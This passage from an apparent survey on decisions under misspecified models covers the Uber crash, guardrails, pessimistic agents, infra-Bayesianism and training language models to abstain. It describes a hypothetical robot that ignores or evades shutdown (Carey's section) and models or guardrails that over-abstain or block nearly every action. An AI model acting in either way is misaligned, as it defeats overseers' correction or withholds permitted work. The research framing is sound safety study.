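The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past movement and from a goal typical of its class, such as following a lane. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the labels and predictions:

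| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moves along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moves along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
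| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. It also disregarded an object's past movement whenever the label changed. It therefore processed a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them stationary. The repeated changes were a sign that none of the labels fitted, but the software had no rule for responding to them.

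The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back from braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to step in, but the software gave her no alert when the delay began, and she was looking down. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor, so the treatment of unknown objects was only part of the explanation.

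Still, the car had room to stop. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. A catch-all category needs a response such as slowing down or asking someone, but the car was programmed to carry on when it classified something as "other".

### When asking beats proceeding

How probable must an unlisted danger be before a system should stop and ask? Suppose that proceeding is worth 1 if all goes well and −100 if some unlisted harmful hypothesis is true. Asking first is worth 0.8 either way, because it costs time. If the harmful hypotheses have a total probability of *p*, proceeding is worth on average

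(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−100) = 1 − 101*p*

Asking is better when this is less than 0.8, which happens when *p* is greater than 0.2/101, or about 0.2%. The threshold depends on how bad the harm is and how much asking costs:

| Value if harm occurs | Threshold if asking is worth 0.8 | Threshold if asking is worth 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.8% | 0.09% |
| −100 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| −1,000 | 0.02% | 0.001% |

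The probability *p* is smaller than the catch-all's posterior, because many unlisted hypotheses would make no difference to the action. If the catch-all has a posterior of 1%, asking is the better choice when harmful hypotheses account for at least a fifth of that. After five positive strips, the food inspector's catch-all had a posterior of 66%. With these payoffs, she should run another test before closing the restaurant if hypotheses under which closing it would be a disaster account for even 0.3% of that 66%.

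Choosing an action can be much easier than estimating *p*. A designer who can't tell whether *p* is 1% or 10% doesn't need to find out, because asking is better in both cases.

### If asking can go wrong too

The calculation assumed that asking is safe, but any action could go wrong in ways nobody has listed. A question might reach the wrong person, or the delay might be fatal. If asking leads to the same disaster with probability *q*, it is worth 0.8 − 100.8*q*, and it beats proceeding only if *p* exceeds *q* by more than about 0.2 percentage points. A designer with no reason to think one action riskier than the other should set *p* equal to *q*, which makes proceeding the better choice. Comparing only the worst conceivable outcomes doesn't favor asking either, because the worst outcome is −100 for both actions.

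So the case for asking requires some evidence that *p* is larger than *q*, which a track record can provide. If a system has asked 10,000 times without a disaster, Laplace's rule of succession puts the risk of the next question at about 1 in 10,000, whereas a new kind of action has no such record. Asking also usually leaves the system free to proceed later, while proceeding may be irreversible.

Neither argument always holds. Braking was the cautious option in Tempe, but it has its own risks. Before the crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. Asking also depends on someone answering properly, and the operator in Tempe spent about a third of the drive looking down. Suppose *p* is 1%, asking is otherwise safe, and the person approves without looking half the time. Asking is then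 worth about 0.3 instead of 0.8, which removes most of its benefit but is still better than proceeding, which is worth −0.01.

The formal rules below differ mainly in how they decide which unlisted dangers count and how much.

### A penalty for distance from the listed models

Economists have developed a rule for people who use several models and suspect that all of them are wrong. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derive it from axioms about preferences. In its most tractable form, the value of an action is

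V = minimum over all distributions *P* of [average payoff under *P* + λ × D(*P* ‖ nearest listed model)]

D is relative entropy. We can picture an opponent who chooses the probabilities to make the action look as bad as possible, but incurs a penalty, scaled by λ, for moving away from the listed models. A low λ represents a strong fear that the models are wrong. When λ is infinite, the opponent can choose only among the listed models, and the rule becomes the older one of judging each action by its worst average payoff under any of them.

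Suppose there is one listed model, and it gives proceeding a 1 in 10,000 chance of the −100 outcome. For a single model, the value has a simple formula:

V = −λ × ln(average of e^(−payoff/λ) under the model)

| λ | Probability of harm that the opponent chooses | Value of proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.01% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.03% | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.08% | 0.97 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 71% | −11.3 |

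Asking is worth 0.8, so it is better than proceeding once λ falls below about 22. The value of proceeding drops very quickly as λ falls further, so choosing λ is as delicate as choosing a reserve.

The rule can't protect against an outcome that has zero probability in every listed model, because the penalty for giving such an outcome any probability is infinite. If the model's chance of harm were exactly zero, proceeding would be worth 1 whatever λ was. A model in which "other" objects never move would have had this flaw in Tempe. The rule favours asking here for the same reason. Asking is certain to yield 0.8 under the model, so the opponent can't change its value. The rule therefore extends Cromwell's rule from hypotheses to outcomes, since at least one listed model has to give the harmful outcome a positive probability.

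One action clearly beats another when it has the higher value under every model. When the models disagree, the 2021 rule compares the actions' lowest values. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) describes a newer version that can combine the values in other ways. Formenti also studies repeated games between players who fear that their models are wrong. These players can still end up in self-confirming equilibria, but there are fewer such equilibria when feedback is more informative. This counts in favour of asking, which can bring in information that standing still would not.

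### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

The previous rule needs a designer who can say which outcomes are harmful. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent that avoids disasters nobody has described to it. It learns from rewards and can hand over any decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step it does the following:

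1. Rank the hypotheses about the environment by posterior, and keep the top ones until they cover more than a share β of the total, such as 95%.
2. Find the plan whose lowest expected reward under any of these hypotheses is highest.
3. Draw one hypothesis about the environment and one about the mentor at random from their posteriors, and calculate what the mentor would earn if both were true.
4. If this exceeds the plan's lowest expected reward by more than a random margin, or if that lowest reward is zero, let the mentor choose the action. Otherwise follow the plan.

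Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of handing over a decision falls to zero. Their main safety result is that for any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of explosion, the agent will, with high probability, not cause it for the first time.

The proof uses a copy of the true hypothesis that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the data fit both hypotheses equally well, so no amount of experience can rule the copy out. If β is high enough for the copy to remain among the top hypotheses, any plan that immediately causes E has a lowest expected reward of zero. The agent then prefers another plan or lets the mentor decide. The designer doesn't have to identify E, because a sufficiently rich model class contains such a copy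 for every event up to some level of computational complexity.

The probability that the agent breaks the precedent is at most

(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the prior of the true hypothesis and *c* is the copy's prior as a fraction of *w*. If both are 1 in 1,000, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 99.999999%. Letting the mentor act alone at first can help. If that raises the probability of the true hypothesis to one half, a β of 99.9995% is enough.

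This gives a precise meaning to the idea that a familiar action is safer than a new one. The guarantee doesn't cover the mentor's own actions, so the mentor has to be trusted. Cohen and Hutter note that someone who only supervises an agent may not recognise the beginning of a disastrous sequence of actions, even if they would never start one themselves. In their setup, the mentor therefore chooses actions instead of watching for mistakes.

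In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half of the time, however high β is, so it does not simply imitate the mentor. The main practical obstacle is that the agent can run only with very simple model classes.

### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* applies a similar idea to a guardrail, a separate program that checks each action another system proposes. The guardrail estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A simple version would average the hypotheses' predictions of harm, weighted by their posteriors, but the true hypothesis would hardly affect that average while its posterior is low.

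The paper's guardrail instead uses the highest probability of harm predicted by any hypothesis that is still credible. A hypothesis is credible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all more probable hypotheses. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate.

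As in the betting test, the reason is that the posterior of the true hypothesis has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 5% of its prior.

Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the designer wants 95% confidence. Then α must be below 0.005%, say 0.004%. Now consider an action with these estimates:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0 |
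| B | 9.99% | 0 |
| C | 0.01% | 50% |

The average probability of harm is 0.005%, but C is still credible, so the guardrail's figure is 50%. In the ask-or-proceed example, the average would support proceeding, while the guardrail would block the action at any reasonable threshold. The paper lists this excessive caution as an open problem.

Its experiment shows the same trade-off. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options whose rewards depended on ten unknown yes-or-no values, and an episode ended in an "explosion" if a reward was too high. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α near 1, it rejected almost nothing and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the simple average. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its threshold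 was 10% per action, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

The agent's list contained all 1,024 combinations of the ten values, so it always included the true one. The experiment therefore tested how the guardrail handles uncertainty about which listed combination is true, not how it behaves when the true one is missing.

### What survives when the truth is not on the list

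Both guarantees require the true hypothesis to have a positive prior. If its prior is zero, the allowed value of α is zero or less, and Cohen and Hutter's bound divides by zero. The posterior then usually settles on the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy, so the guardrail limits only the harm that those hypotheses predict. A hypothesis can be closest because it forecasts everyday observations very well, yet be completely wrong about an untried action. If it predicts no harm from that action, the guardrail's figure can fall to zero however dangerous the action is.

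Part of Cohen and Hutter's argument holds even if the true hypothesis is not on the list. Suppose the designer gives every hypothesis on the list a copy that predicts zero reward after E, with 1% of the original's prior. Until E happens, each copy's posterior stays at 1% of its original's, so together the copies hold about 1% of the posterior even if every hypothesis is false. With β at 99.5%, the hypotheses outside the top set hold less than 0.5%, so at least one copy must be in the set. The agent will then not cause E unless the mentor does.

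This protection is limited because the system must be able to tell which actions would count as E, and because the copies for different events share the available prior, which leaves very little for most events that nobody has thought of. The performance guarantees also disappear, so the agent may keep asking forever or choose badly among actions that already have a precedent.

Work on *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that predicts without pursuing goals of its own, leaves a related gap. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. Its training data distinguish direct observations from people's claims, so "the bridge is safe" and "the builder said the bridge is safe" are different statements. Training never rewards the predictor for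 the effects of its answers.

A guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted log odds of harm from releasing it are too far above those from staying silent. This comparison accounts for the possibility that staying silent is also harmful. But the rule depends on the ratio of the two risks, not their difference, so risks of 2% and 0.5% get almost the same score as risks of 2 in a million and 0.5 in a million.

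The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose errors would let serious harm past the guardrail:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Before training starts, some share of the predictors at each level of training error is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the most that training can multiply it by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such errors.

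The theorem measures danger by the posterior's predictions, not by what would really happen. Bengio and colleagues say that whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems". In the inspector's case, a predictor could match her original posterior perfectly and still report near certainty that the kitchen ignores the precautions. It would be honest in the paper's sense but could not warn her about contaminated strips. The paper explicitly excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. Its proof addresses the concern that a predictor might learn to deceive, so a designer who worries about missing hypotheses needs another safeguard.

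### When a wrong reward class stops an agent from deferring

Asking is useful only if the system then acts on the answer. A robot that is unsure of a person's goals has a reason to follow instructions, because they carry information about those goals. Some researchers hoped that this uncertainty would be enough to ensure that a robot follows them, but the robot's reason to do so depends on which goals it considers possible.

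In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The robot assumes the person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, estimates the weights from past orders, and takes the action that looks best under those weights. If the model is correct and the person sometimes makes mistakes, the best robot of this kind does better than one that obeys every order.

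A robot may treat a sensible order as a mistake if its model lacks a feature that people care about. Suppose a robot can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast, and speed is the only feature in its model. Driving fast is best if speed has a positive weight, and driving slowly is best if the weight is negative, so no weight makes medium speed the single best choice. If someone orders medium speed because they care about both safety and time, the robot will treat the order as a mistake.

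In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still outperformed the robot that always obeyed. So a designer who is unsure whether a feature matters should include it.

Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. A robot that uses the weights under which the orders are most probable should follow almost any first order, because a single order is easy to explain. Their robot obeys its first ten orders and checks what share of them it would have followed if each had been the first. If the share is clearly below 100%, some feature is probably missing, and the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than the standard one when features were missing and equally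 well when they weren't. The method pairs a catch-all hypothesis, that some feature is missing, with an action, which is to keep obeying. The test would not detect a missing feature if every order were still easy to explain without it.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a more serious error, in which the robot's reward function is wrong. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the risky action at 2 or 54 instead. It then takes the risky action whatever the person says, so the −50 outcome occurs in 5% of all cases. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

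Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by ignoring it. If the designer instead hard-codes the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. This earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situation where the command works, a faulty one will, and the average is negative again.

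Carey tries two repairs. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down and achieve nothing. A reward equal to what the robot would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the shutdown command slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises that reward. Carey concludes that it is safer to rely on one small, verified shutdown module than on a prior and reward function that must be entirely correct.

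*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for agents that maximize a single expected reward. It proves that no single reward function can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction in a class of problems where the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its reward. It instead proposes separate objectives in strict order of priority, with the safety objectives above the task. The agent's deference then doesn't depend on its estimate of the task's value, but the designer still has to define the safety objectives correctly.

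### Infra-Bayesianism

Another approach is to allow hypotheses that describe some aspects of the world and leave the rest open. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed in a series of forum posts that began in 2020, allows such *partial specifications*. Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it is meant to deal with learning when the truth is not in the model class. Formally, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The true process has to fit one of the hypotheses, but no hypothesis has to describe it completely.

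Kosoy and Pathak (2026) study a game of this kind in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. In each round a learner chooses an option, and an opponent then chooses any distribution of outcomes that the true partial specification allows. The learner doesn't know which specification is true. Suppose the true one is that option A pays at least 60 cents on average and option B pays between 20 and 90 cents. Someone who knew this could guarantee an average of 60 cents by choosing A, so 60 cents is the standard for judging the learner. Even if B pays 90 cents every time, a learner who keeps choosing A meets the standard.

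For a family of problems with linear constraints, Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm whose total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, the shortfall per round is about a tenth as large. The learner does not need to discover everything about the true specification, because possibilities that the opponent never uses do not add to its shortfall.

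*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working agent based on the full theory. The agent can combine hypotheses in an ordinary mixture, which averages them by weight, or in a *Knightian* mixture, named after the economist Frank Knight, which uses the worst case and no weights. Suppose proceeding is worth 1 under one hypothesis and −100 under another, while asking is worth 0.8 under both. If the second hypothesis has a weight of 0.1%, proceeding is worth about 0.9 under an ordinary mixture, so the agent proceeds. Under a Knightian mixture, proceeding is worth −100, so the agent asks. But if asking is also worth −100 under a third hypothesis, the Knightian agent has no reason to prefer either action, and the earlier objection applies again.

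The theory also changes how an agent updates. An agent that considers the worst case can make a plan and then abandon it for no good reason when new data arrive. Suppose a light will turn red or blue. Blue is worth 10 points, and after red the agent must choose between two actions:

| | Chance of red | Points from action A after red | Points from action B after red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 90% | 5 | 3 |
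| Hypothesis 2 | 10% | 0 | 3 |

Before the light changes, a plan to choose A is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5 points under the first hypothesis and 9 under the second. A plan to choose B is worth 3.7 and 9.3. The worst cases are 5.5 and 3.7, so A is the better plan. But if the agent sees a red light and considers only the points still available, the worst cases are 0 for A and 3 for B, so it switches to B. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping the expected points from the blue branch under each hypothesis, so the agent still compares 5.5 with 3.7 and sticks to A.

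In experiments by Aryal and colleagues, the agent had lower worst-case regret than a standard Bayesian agent in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. The method reduces to Bayes' theorem when every hypothesis is a single distribution and every mixture is an ordinary one.

A partial specification can still be false. "Each toss has between a 40% and a 60% chance of heads" covers a coin whose bias drifts within that range, but not one that strictly alternates between heads and tails, since each toss of that coin has a 0% or 100% chance of heads. Widening the range to 0–100% makes the specification true of any coin, but useless for guiding a bet. The methods are also at an early stage. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only problems that have finitely many outcomes and in which the situation doesn't change from one decision to the next. Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small extensions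 of the case they solve efficiently are NP-hard, so efficient algorithms for those extensions probably don't exist.

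## Training language models to allow for missing answers

The methods so far require a written list of hypotheses, which a language model doesn't have. It is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Developers can't simply add a catch-all hypothesis to the model, so they try to train it to reserve probability for answers it has not produced.

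### What a language model can express

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* notes that language models commonly give every string of text a positive probability. Such a model satisfies Cromwell's rule over text. For example, it always gives some probability to the string "The test strips are contaminated."

This is much weaker than giving the explanation a reasonable prior. The probability of a sentence reflects how often people would write it at that point, which may have little to do with whether it is true. Suppose the food inspector asks a model to explain her five positive strips, and contamination appears in one answer out of 100,000. If she asks 1,000 times, there is only about a 1% chance that it appears in any of the answers. In practice, the model's hypotheses are the explanations it generates, and the true one can be missing even though the model could express it.

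A language model can give every string some probability and still have a restricted model class, which contains only the distributions over text that its parameters can produce. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. The model should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both openings end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for both. If they are equally common, it is wrong at least half of the time, however much text it is trained on.

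### Why facts seen once lead to errors

A model that gives every string a positive probability will sometimes write something false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, gives a lower limit on how often calibrated models do this for facts that follow no rule, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. By the Good–Turing estimate, the missing mass for such facts (the total probability of those absent from the training data) is close to the share of them that appear in the data exactly once.

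The theorem applies to models that are calibrated in the special sense that the probabilities they give to statements match how often such statements occur in ordinary text. A calibrated model has to give statements it has never seen about as much probability as they have in real text. But it can't distinguish the unseen true statements from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to false ones. If half of all facts about lunch appear only once, about half of the model's statements about lunch will be false. References to published articles usually appear many times, so the theorem doesn't imply that models will invent them. Models are known for inventing them often, which must have another cause.

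Kalai and colleagues extend the result to questions and allow "I don't know" as a valid answer. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share of them whose question is answered only once in the data. *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. A birthday question has 364 possible wrong answers, so *E* is 364. If *s* is 20% and there are a billion examples, a calibrated model gets at least 19% of birthdays wrong. With a million examples, this minimum falls to 8%.

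This limit applies to *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't make errors inevitable, since a program that looks up answers in a reliable database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. It is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because its answers don't resemble ordinary text. But a model can stop imitating the frequencies of text and still state accurate confidence in its answers, which is the kind of calibration that matters to a user.

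### Innovation

Giving up this calibration is not enough to eliminate errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's *innovation rate* as the total probability it gives to statements not in its training data. If the training data contain only true statements, a model can make false ones only by innovating. Das and Srivastava prove that, conversely, a model that innovates will almost always make some false statements.

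Suppose at most *K* statements are true and *U* statements are absent from the training data. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the share of the model's innovation that falls on false statements is at least

1 − *K*/(δ*U*)

If *K*/*U* is one in a million and δ is 1%, that share is at least 99.99%. The result doesn't require the model to be calibrated. More training data can't eliminate false statements as long as the model keeps innovating.

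Das and Srivastava trained very simple language models on 2,350 customer reviews. People and four large language models then judged whether each generated text could be a review. The share they rejected closely tracked the share that was not in the training data.

The theorem assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so it does not cover statements a model could work out. For example, a model that has learned to add can correctly state sums it has never seen. A ban on innovation would also prevent a model from suggesting any explanation not already in its training data. Das and Srivastava say that feedback may reduce false statements while innovation continues. The program that learned invented words worked this way, by letting a language model propose new rules and then testing them.

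### Scoring answers against a confidence target

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this by rewarding guessing. A typical test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

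The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost *L*. A model whose best answer has probability *p* of being right expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is positive when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solve:

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

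| Confidence target *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) awards 4 points for a correct answer and deducts 0.5, 1 or 2 points for a wrong one. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when confidence is above 11%, 20% or 33%, respectively. The next section covers tests of this kind.

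In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) recommend stating the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adapt to it. They tested four leading models from late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention the scoring rule.

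| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score if errors cost 1 | Score with safeguard if errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard improved every score that penalized errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for every model. The models were also overconfident. When the question included the rule for scoring errors, and the penalty was equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than they would have done by answering "I don't know" every time.

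The 2026 paper, written mostly by OpenAI researchers, also comments on the company's guidance for its models, which ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The paper calls this ranking vague because it has no numbers. Any penalty above zero for a wrong answer fits the ranking, so it doesn't settle whether a model should answer at 10% confidence or only at 90%.

### Rewarding stated confidence

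A developer can build similar incentives into training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward both the answer and the model's confidence in it:

1. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states a confidence *q*.
2. A program checks the answer and records *c*, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
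3. The reward is *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the squared penalty averages (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The expected reward is therefore

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. If that probability is 60%, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20.

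Some scoring rules that encourage honesty would fail here. If log loss replaced the squared penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model states its confidence honestly. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score 0, so the model would learn to give wrong answers on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that required two paragraphs of evidence. They removed one paragraph in a third of the examples and both in another third. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

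| | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the task used in training, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On six other sets of questions, it halved the original error, but stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

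A single confidence figure doesn't show how much probability a model reserves for missing answers. If the model gives its answer 40%, the other 60% covers both the alternatives it considered and those it didn't. To separate them, a designer would have to ask for a probability for each answer it considered and another for "something else".

### Rewarding "I don't know"

A simpler scheme leaves out the confidence figure. *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer, which amounts to a confidence target of 50%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) makes the reward for "I don't know" adjustable. If that reward is *r*, answering pays when 2*p* − 1 is greater than *r*, or

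*p* > (1 + *r*)/2

A reward of 0.5 therefore sets the target at 75%.

*TruthRL* uses a common training method that samples several responses to each question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose a group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know". If responses are scored only as right or wrong, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them. The three-way reward scores "I don't know" higher than a wrong answer, which puts it above the group's average, so the model learns to produce it more often.

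*KARL* (2026) found that groups of this kind dominate what the model learns about abstaining, and that a fixed three-way reward can make the model abstain on everything. Every response in a group then earns the same reward, so comparing the responses produces no training signal to move the model back toward answering.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), reinforcement learning gave inconclusive results that varied between training runs. A separate model that chose which answers to show worked better, letting the system answer more questions with a lower error rate. Automatic grading in the study sometimes marked valid answers as wrong, which could teach a model to abstain when it was right.

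### Training on questions with no answer

Developers can also train a model on questions it should decline. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, had a language model rewrite competition maths problems to make them unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary number. In a sample they checked, 87% of the rewrites were correct. They then trained models with a reward of 1 for solving a solvable problem or answering "I don't know" to an unsolvable one, and 0 otherwise.

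Ordinary training on solvable problems had made models worse at declining. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, declined 30% of the problems in a set of unanswerable maths questions before training and 8% afterwards. Replacing 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones largely fixed this:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary training | With 10% unsolvable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable maths questions declined | 8% | 85% |
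| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 9% | 99% |
| Accuracy on school maths | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy on harder maths (MATH-500) | 72% | 72% |
| Accuracy on a 2023 competition | 57% | 50% |

A larger share of unsolvable problems cost more. With half of the problems unsolvable, the average accuracy of a Llama model fell from 36% to 25%. The reward helps explain why. Let *m* be the share of unsolvable problems, and consider a problem that shows no sign of being one. If the model would solve it with probability *s* when it is solvable, answering earns (1 − *m*) × *s* on average and "I don't know" earns *m*. Declining is then the better choice when

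*s* < *m*/(1 − *m*)

With a 10% share, the model should decline such problems if it has less than an 11% chance of solving them. The threshold rises to 43% with a 30% share, and with a 50% share the model should decline unless it is certain to succeed.

### Removing the right option

Another kind of training takes a multiple-choice question and replaces the right option with "none of the above". Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, trained Llama 3 8B as follows:

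1. Write three versions of each question: the original, one with "none of the above" in place of the right option, and one with it in place of a wrong option.
2. Have the model answer each version eight times, and keep questions that produce both right and wrong answers.
3. Train the model either to imitate the right answers or to prefer them to the wrong ones.

A comparison model had the same sort of training without any "none of the above" options.

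| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | Comparison model | Trained by imitation | Trained by preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None of the above" is right | 28.5% | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| "None of the above" is offered but wrong | 64.1% | 55.0% | 54.7% |
| "None of the above" is not offered | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% |

Preference training raised accuracy by 29 points when the right answer was missing and lowered it by 9 points when it was listed. If every question offers "none of the above", the trained model is more accurate overall only when that option is right more than 24% of the time. If the right answer is missing from 2% of questions, accuracy is about 55% with the training and 63% without it. A designer might still accept that loss if overlooking a missing answer is much worse than other errors.

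Tam and colleagues suggest that the comparison model did well on the second row because it avoided "none of the above", which left it fewer wrong options to choose from. But avoiding that option is a good policy when it is rarely the correct answer.

Choosing "Cannot be determined" too often can be worse than choosing it too rarely. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added this option to questions where it was never the right answer. After preference training, one small model chose it for 86.5% of the questions on a science test, and its accuracy fell by 49 points.

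### Correcting for a different rate of missing answers

A model trained this way learns how often answers were missing from its training set and uses that rate as its prior. Suppose answers were missing from 30% of the training questions but are missing from only 2% of the questions it gets in use. If the model was well calibrated on the training questions, then when it gives "the answer is missing" a probability of 50% in use, that probability is far too high.

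Bayes' theorem supplies the correction. In training, the prior odds that an answer was missing were 30 to 70. The model states even odds, so the details of this question must have multiplied the prior odds by 70/30. In use, the prior odds are 2 to 98, so the correct odds are

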